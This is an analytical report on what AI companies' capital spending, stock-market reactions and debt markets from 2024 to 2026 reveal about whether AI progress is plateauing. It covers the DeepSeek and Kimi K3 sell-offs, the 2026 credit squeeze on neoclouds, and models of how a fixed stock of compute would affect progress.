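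The companies didn't change course. On 29 January Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that heavy spending on infrastructure would be "a strategic advantage over time", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company needed the spending to relieve its shortage of capacity (VOA, 2025). Microsoft had just spent $22.6 billion in a quarter and expected to spend similar amounts in the next two, according to RCR Wireless' *AI infrastructure investment updates from Microsoft, Meta*. Both companies were then paying for most of their data centres with their own cash, so a few days of falling share prices didn't threaten their plans. A company that depends on lenders would have less freedom to ignore such falls.

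### Eighteen months later

Investors responded much faster to the next big Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Prices moved almost immediately after its launch on 16 July 2026. The table compares the two episodes using Taboga's figures.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
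| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI lab) | – | −35.1% |

The broad index fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. K3 was close to the best American models, and running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors saw it mainly as another strong competitor, and the labs with the most similar products suffered most.

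The response may have been quicker because investors learned from DeepSeek to watch Chinese releases more closely. But two episodes are too few to establish a trend, and the July figures are particularly hard to interpret because companies were reporting their results, investors were already revaluing chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga does not try to separate these influences, so some of the July fall may have had nothing to do with K3.

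### The scaling reports of November 2024

The closest thing so far to a scare about AI progress stalling came in November 2024, two months before the DeepSeek crash. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. For years, labs had improved models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text, but the gains from this now seemed to be shrinking. Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery".

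In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor were struck by how fast opinion changed on so little new evidence. They accepted that labs had trained larger models and held them back, but thought the labs might have done so because the models were barely better than GPT-4, because they had technical trouble with such large training runs, or because they needed more time to refine the results.

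They also suggested why the change came all at once. More than two years had passed since OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so it was getting harder to believe that the next generation was just late. Once one company admitted to problems, it was easier for others to do the same. OpenAI had also previewed o1 in September, which gave companies another way of improving models to talk about. This resembles the models of sudden recognition in which firms keep bad news private until one of them acts on it, except that here the companies changed what they said and not what they spent.

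The five hyperscalers' capital spending rose by 69% in 2025. Some of that was already on order when the reports came out in November 2024, so not all of it was a response to them. But Alphabet raised its 2025 plan to $85 billion partway through the year and spent $91 billion. If it had taken the reports as a reason to cut back, it would have let its existing orders run out instead of adding to them.

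How investors reacted to the reports is less clear. Andrews and Farboodi's study doesn't measure this, because none of the labs it covers released a major model between 12 September 2024 and 30 January 2025. Even a window of 30 trading days on either side of each release leaves out all of November.

### From pre-training to reasoning

After November 2024, labs put more of their computing power into reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They also used more computing power each time a model answered a question, an approach called inference scaling.

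OpenAI still tried a bigger pre-trained model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 to widespread disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train it than it had used for GPT-4.5. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

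A shortage of chips partly explains the drop in the size of pre-training runs, which would have looked like a collapse to anyone who judged progress by it. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, pre-training it would have taken about 10²⁷ calculations. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of that size would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and test ideas, and it could get similar gains from reasoning with much less computation.

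A lab in this position wouldn't cut its orders. Suppose it wants 100 units of computing power (40 for pre-training, 20 for reasoning and 40 for its users) but can get only 70. If pre-training then disappoints and the lab wants only 10 units for it, the total falls to 70, which the lab already has. If reasoning also turns out better than expected and the lab wants 50 units for it, the total returns to 100 and the lab is again 30 units short.

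A lab that had all 100 units to begin with, however, would have 30 to spare after the same disappointment, and it would need fewer chips unless it found another use for them. Money therefore moves from one method to another if computing power is scarce or a promising alternative is available, and both were true in 2025. In a general plateau, no method would be improving models much, so only demand from users could keep the chips in use.

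Reasoning also directly increased the need for computing power, because a model uses more of it per question when it writes thousands of words of working before answering. Narayanan and colleagues expected reasoning to bring rapid gains at first, mostly in areas like programming and mathematics, but were more doubtful about the long run. When they had a model retry a coding problem until an automatic check accepted its answer, even slight flaws in the check could make results worse after about ten attempts.

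They also noticed that the early reasoning models worked poorly as agents. On their test of reproducing published research, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 24%, compared with 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. They thought this would be fairly easy to fix, and the day-long programming tasks that agents now finish suggest they were right. An investor who sold everything because of the November reports would have missed two years of rapid progress.

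The labs were lucky, however, that OpenAI had already previewed o1 when the reports appeared, so companies could see a replacement for pre-training before most people knew they needed one. Next time, news of a slowdown may come before a replacement is available. Labs can't keep raising reasoning's share of their computing power indefinitely, and in 2025 Epoch AI's researchers expected large pre-training runs to return, with the first run of 10²⁷ calculations in about 2027.

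The episode also suggests that insiders' advantage in forecasting is short-lived. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that it lasts a few months at most, because many labs are close to the frontier and some publish their methods. That was long enough for insiders to know about o1 and keep building with some confidence, but it is too short for them to know whether a data centre that opens in three years will have a better method to run.

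### Analysts follow the companies

In the winter of 2025–26, professional analysts didn't spot a change in spending before the companies announced it. Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, published in November by the research firm CreditSights, forecast that the five hyperscalers would spend $602 billion in 2026. They expected spending growth to halve, from an estimated 73% in 2025 to 36% in 2026.

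Chalfin and Pugh's forecast for hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending had risen only to about $620 billion by January. After the companies reported fourth-quarter results and gave guidance for the year, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) raised it to about $750 billion, or 67% growth, in *Raising Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* on 9 February. That revision accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the increase since November.

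Chalfin and Pugh's estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were well above the consensus, but all three companies' guidance was higher still, so most other analysts were further off. Reinicke reports that just before the results, the average forecast for those companies and Microsoft together was roughly $475 billion. After they reported, the total was at least $640 billion, about 35% higher, although differences in how people count leases may account for some of the gap.

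Analysts can change a spending forecast by a fifth within weeks, but they do so in response to company guidance. A rising forecast therefore adds little evidence of AI progress beyond the guidance itself. Analysts would also be unlikely to give early warning of a cut. If a company decided in February to spend less and announced it with its April results, most forecasts would probably stay too high until April.

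### What news of a plateau would look like

There has been no general plateau in AI progress, so nobody has observed how investors or companies respond to one. The nearest cases were the failure of one method while another was taking over, and 13 releases that forecasters found slightly disappointing. A fall in AI shares wouldn't show that progress had stopped, because cheaper models and new competitors have caused such falls.

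The pattern across companies would be more informative. When DeepSeek made AI look cheaper, chipmakers' shares fell while those of some of their customers rose. When Kimi K3 added a competitor, shares in the labs most like that competitor fell the most. If investors believed that models had stopped improving, shares in both chipmakers and frontier labs should fall, while companies that had lost value because AI threatened their business should recover. For example, companies that maintain old computer systems should regain some of the value they lost in February 2026.

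Investors might not react to a plateau on a single day. DeepSeek gave them a price and a product that anyone could try, whereas a plateau would become apparent only over several generations of models. Share prices would probably fall after one weak release, and investors would then regain some confidence when a rival did better, as they did when Google's Gemini 3 followed GPT-5 in 2025. Companies revise their spending guidance only once a quarter, and in 2025 they didn't cut it after a single bad quarter of news about pre-training. Judging by that record, share prices would fall well before spending did, and would probably also fall several times when no plateau was coming.

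## Can spending fall while progress continues?

In autumn 2026, lenders became much more reluctant to finance some AI data centres, and analysts cut their forecasts for the companies that depend most on borrowing. AI models kept improving, but total spending didn't fall, because the hyperscalers kept to their plans. Even if spending had fallen by a fifth, compute might still have grown, because each year's chips do more for the same money.

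### What happened to borrowing

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt to pay for AI in June and about $23 billion in September, according to an October Morgan Stanley note described by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. In September no company sold AI bonds in the American investment-grade market, where the most creditworthy companies borrow.

June was an unusual month, however. Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026) gives Morgan Stanley's total at the end of May, and subtracting one running total from the next fills in most of the year:

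| Period in 2026 | AI debt issued ($ billion) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–May | 236 | 47 |
| June | 113 | 113 |
| July–August | 94 | 47 |
| September | 23 | 23 |
| October to early November | 180 | – |

September was therefore 80% below June but only about 50% below the usual level. The figure in the last row comes from a total of $646 billion in Morgan Stanley's November note, as reported in 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷，大摩警告新交易门槛抬升，“新云”债券波动或加剧* (2026), and is probably too high. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) gives a separate count, in which companies issued $80 billion in November up to about the 29th and only June was higher. By that count, October must have been below $80 billion, so Morgan Stanley may have widened its definition or added late deals to earlier months.

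Both counts show that borrowing recovered strongly, and by either one companies borrowed more in 2026 than the $570 billion Morgan Stanley forecast in June. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve measure had passed $680 billion by October, but that measure covers different kinds of debt.

Riskier borrowers did not share in the recovery. Companies with low credit ratings borrowed about $14 billion for AI in September, of which SoftBank borrowed $10 billion. In October the total fell to $5 billion, all borrowed by Volta Infrastructure Holdings, which had to pay a rate of more than 11%. Morgan Stanley expected this part of the market to stay weak until the end of the year.

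### CoreWeave and Oracle

CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week in October, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026), which draws on reports in the Financial Times, The New York Times and Axios. Bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that the company would fail to meet its obligations.

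CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, and its chief executive said it was "largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). But investors were worried about the timing of its contracts. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents out the computing power for much shorter periods. One of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). A company in this position can fail if it can't refinance, even when every chip is in use.

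Higher interest rates can also make a neocloud cancel a project even if its expectations for AI haven't changed. Suppose it borrows $10 billion for chips and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years. It would pay about $2.4 billion a year at 7% interest and $2.7 billion at 11%. If it expects the chips to bring in $2.6 billion a year after running costs, the project would make money at 7% and lose money at 11%.

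Oracle had agreed to lease Project Jupiter, a data centre planned in New Mexico as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, and about 20 banks had lent the developers $18 billion. Over the summer the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were then trading at 77 cents on the dollar and that the cost of insuring its debt against default rose.

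The 77-cent price makes investors' fear of default look greater than it is, because long bonds lose a lot of value whenever interest rates rise. A 29-year bond that pays 6% a year falls to about 88 cents if investors demand 7%, even from a safe borrower. Investors also sold other bonds for data centres that Oracle was due to rent, but those prices had partly recovered by the end of the day. Oracle says the project is on schedule, and the notice doesn't cancel Oracle's lease.

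### Why lenders pulled back

Morgan Stanley gave three reasons for the September drop: companies had borrowed early, over the summer; new data centres faced regulatory and political obstacles; and interest rates had risen sharply, so developers might have to renegotiate some deals. It ruled out a shortage of capital or a deterioration in the underlying business. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5%, which raised costs for every borrower. Investor demand had also fallen. In February investors offered almost five times as much money as Big Tech's bond sales needed, but by July they offered less than twice as much, according to Masoni (2026), in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

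Many of the obstacles were physical. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that half of the large data centres announced for 2026 had yet to break ground by October, and that first-time developers accounted for almost half of the planned American capacity. Bryant also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US developers will have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they need to run the chips the bank expects manufacturers to sell. Microsoft reportedly withdrew from a planned data centre in Essex, England, where the grid isn't expected to supply enough power until the 2030s.

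Local opposition added to the delays. In July New York became the first American state to halt construction of large new data centres, with a one-year moratorium. The Financial Times counted more than 1,000 American communities that tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026. The regulatory data firm RegLayer found at least 47 large projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) describes all 47 as having fallen through, but if Parekh's summary of the same article is right, some are only delayed.

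Doubts about revenue come closest to doubts about AI itself, but revenue can fall short while models improve. The research firm Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will be $4.9 trillion less than data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. 董 (2026) reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* that some bond investors also stayed away because they didn't know when AI would become profitable.

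In these accounts, no lender, analyst or company is quoted blaming stalled AI models. Borrowers were unlikely to tell their lenders that the technology had stopped improving, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believed. Lenders and analysts had no such reason to hold back and were already listing the other risks, so the absence of this one is better evidence that they didn't see a stall.

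### How much did spending plans change?

Forecasts fell much further for neoclouds than for hyperscalers. In early December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capex to 2030 by about 40%, according to 蕃新聞's *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026). The next table compares this with other forecasts from the second half of the year.

| Forecaster | What it forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Growth in hyperscaler capex | 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027, 6% in 2028 |
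| Morgan Stanley, November | Leading cloud companies' capex in 2027 | Unchanged |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Neocloud capex to 2030 | Cut from $1,270 billion to $755 billion |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Microsoft's data-centre spending | Cut by 11% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Amazon's data-centre spending | Cut by 2% |

Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts gave construction, financing and permits as the main reasons. They also listed accelerating demand among the conditions that had favoured rapid expansion until mid-2026, and said nearly all of those conditions had since weakened. That doesn't fit well with CoreWeave's full order book, unless demand was still growing but no longer speeding up.

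The neocloud cut affects total spending less than its size suggests. In 2025 xAI and four neoclouds together spent about a tenth as much as the five hyperscalers, so a 40% cut to their budgets would have reduced the combined total by under 4%. Their share of spending is probably larger now, because neoclouds have been growing fast.

The hyperscalers had barely changed their 2026 guidance between July and October, and they signed more leases during the squeeze. Morgan Stanley's strategists expected the four largest to maintain their planned investment despite higher borrowing costs, while companies with lower credit ratings might have to limit theirs (EconoTimes, *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing*, 2026). Lenders were still willing to fund the large companies. Amazon had borrowed about $99 billion during the year and Alphabet about $80 billion, according to Brill's *Who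 pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). Brill manages bond funds at Invesco that may hold this debt, so he has an interest in the market staying calm, but he also expects lenders to become more demanding.

The hyperscalers could also lose outside funding. The rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, and the bond manager Pimco sold about half of its large holdings of debt tied to Meta and Oracle data centres. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027. Analysts on average expected six large companies, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, to spend $1–1.1 trillion that year. If lenders and shareholders refused to cover that shortfall, the companies could still pay for $800–900 billion from their own cash. That is about what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026, so losing all outside funding would leave total spending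 roughly flat, though Oracle would have to cut much more than Alphabet.

### How far could spending fall before compute stopped growing?

The next table estimates how much compute would be available if spending slowed. It assumes that hyperscaler capex rises 25% in 2027, as UBS forecasts, and then shows three possible changes in 2028. Like the earlier calculations, it also assumes that equipment works in the year of purchase and the year after, and that all capex goes on compute.

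| Change in capex in 2028 | Growth in compute if compute per dollar improves 40% a year | Growth in compute if it stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| +6% (UBS forecast) | 58% | 14% |
| −20% | 35% | 0% |
| −59% | 0% | −22% |

Spending could fall by a fifth and the stock of working compute would still grow by about a third, provided chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate. If a shortage of memory or power cancelled out that improvement, the same cut would stop growth. Equipment also lasts longer than the two years assumed here, which would further reduce the effect of a cut.

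Slower growth in compute would still mean slower progress. Before the squeeze, the compute that AI labs used for research and development had been doubling about every six months. Growth of 58% a year is a doubling every 18 months. Given the proportional link between compute and time horizon, the doubling time for time horizon would rise from 7 months to about 21. Labs could avoid some of this slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's compute or by finding better methods, which AI may now be helping them do faster.

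### What was driving progress in 2026?

METR's November assessment of Anthropic and an October report by Google DeepMind differ on how much AI was contributing to research. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, thought AI's help probably explained most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR separated AI's help from other causes.

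Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

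The two findings may both be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, and METR's result covers well-specified tasks, where models have improved most. AI may also have helped keep progress steady at Google DeepMind. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would normally slow unless researchers had more compute or more help. The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless he was talking about newer work or giving AI more credit for its help.

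### Progress on a fixed stock of compute

The difference between the two accounts would matter a lot if compute stopped growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, about half of the growth in time horizon comes directly from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms. If the stock of compute were fixed, the growth from larger training runs would stop at once, and the growth from better algorithms would fade as ideas got harder to find.

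If AI gives researchers no extra help, which is roughly how Google DeepMind described its position in October, the time horizon's doubling time would immediately rise from 7 months to about 14. If β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1 and algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would halve after about ten months, raising the doubling time to about 29 months.

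AI assistance could replace some of the missing compute by helping researchers to choose better experiments and make fewer mistakes. In the model, this would have the same effect as having more experimental compute. Let h be the rate at which AI assistance raises the value of each unit of experimental compute. With the stock fixed, the time horizon would eventually grow at:

g(Y) = γ × (λ/β) × h ≈ 0.454 × 0.95 × h ≈ 0.43h

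If R&D compute stopped growing, the value of each unit of compute would have to double about every 3 months, or increase about 16-fold a year, to keep the time horizon doubling every 7 months. R&D compute itself had been growing about fourfold a year. AI help would have to improve very fast to replace that growth completely.

It wouldn't need to do so for progress to stay fast by past standards. Suppose Anthropic's earlier pace was 1, its recent pace is 2, and AI assistance accounts for three-quarters of the increase. METR said "most" but didn't publish a share that could be used here. Other causes then contribute 1.25, and about half of that would vanish when training compute stopped growing. Progress would at first be about 1.4 times as fast as the old pace, and would slow to about three-quarters of the old pace once the rest of the 1.25 had faded.

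This example may be too optimistic in assuming that AI help would keep increasing at the same rate. AI has become more useful to researchers partly because models have improved, and that improvement came partly from more compute. AI agents also use compute, so a lab with a fixed supply would have to take some from experiments or customers. Anthropic was expanding its computing capacity quickly during the period METR studied, so METR's findings don't show how well AI-assisted research works without that expansion.

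### Signs of a plateau and signs of a credit squeeze

If spending falls, five signs would help forecasters tell whether companies have lost confidence in AI progress or just can't get the money.

| Sign | Cut caused by financing | Cut caused by a plateau | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cuts first | Companies with weak credit | Frontier labs and their best-informed backers, even those with cash | Neoclouds and new developers |
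| What labs cut | Whatever they can't afford | Large training runs, while they keep serving users | No clear general cut |
| Chip rental prices | Rise, because fewer new chips arrive | Fall, unless users take up the spare capacity | Rising |
| Lab revenue | Limited by capacity | Flattens at several labs as cheaper models catch up | Rising at Anthropic, flat at OpenAI |
| Larger training runs | Good results, but fewer runs | Disappointing results at several labs | Models still improving |

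The first sign was fairly easy to read in 2026 because neoclouds depended on lenders and the largest hyperscalers mostly didn't. It will be harder to read in 2027 if Brill's forecast of negative cash flow is right, because a credit squeeze would then affect the hyperscalers directly. A cut in orders would be most informative if it came from a company such as Alphabet, which sees its own unreleased models, while that company could still borrow cheaply.

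If a lab that is short of money cuts training, it may or may not have lost confidence in larger runs. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, whereas a training run may not pay off for a year, so a lab in financial trouble would cut training first even if it expected excellent results. The same cut would be stronger evidence of lost confidence at a lab with plenty of cash. If several such labs moved compute from training to customers when extra capacity was cheap, they would probably have decided that larger runs were no longer worth it.

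Chip rents can help show whether spending is falling because neoclouds can't finance new data centres or because labs have lost interest in larger training runs. Rents should rise in the first case, because fewer new chips come onto the market, and fall in the second, because labs release chips that someone else has to rent. Thoelcke reports that prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30–50% in a quarter, and that Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Those figures fit a shortage of supply much better than a loss of demand.

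AI progress could plateau even while chip rents stayed high, because people might use existing models enough to take up all the capacity labs no longer needed for research. Suppliers can also disguise weak demand. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, so CoreWeave could keep reporting that its chips were sold after ordinary customers had started to leave. The prices outside customers pay under new contracts would be a better guide to demand than the share of chips in use.

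Revenue is also an imperfect sign of progress, because it can keep growing for years after models stop improving. A revenue slowdown at one lab, like OpenAI's in October and November, is as likely to come from competition as from a plateau in progress. A plateau would be a much more likely explanation if revenue flattened at all the leading labs while they had spare capacity and cheaper models were matching theirs.

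The results of larger training runs are the most direct evidence, but a credit squeeze could make them scarce. If no lab can afford a much larger run, nobody will find out whether it would have worked. Progress would slow for lack of compute, just as falling research budgets may have slowed optical transmission after the telecoms crash. Anyone who looked only at the release dates of new models could mistake that slowdown for a plateau.

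A forecaster can reduce this confusion by measuring progress per doubling of compute instead of per year. Suppose the growth rate of R&D compute halves because lenders withdraw, and the time horizon, which had been doubling every four months, starts doubling every eight. Each doubling of compute still brings as much progress as before, so the loss of financing can explain the whole slowdown. If the time horizon instead starts doubling every two years, each doubling of compute also brings less progress than it used to.
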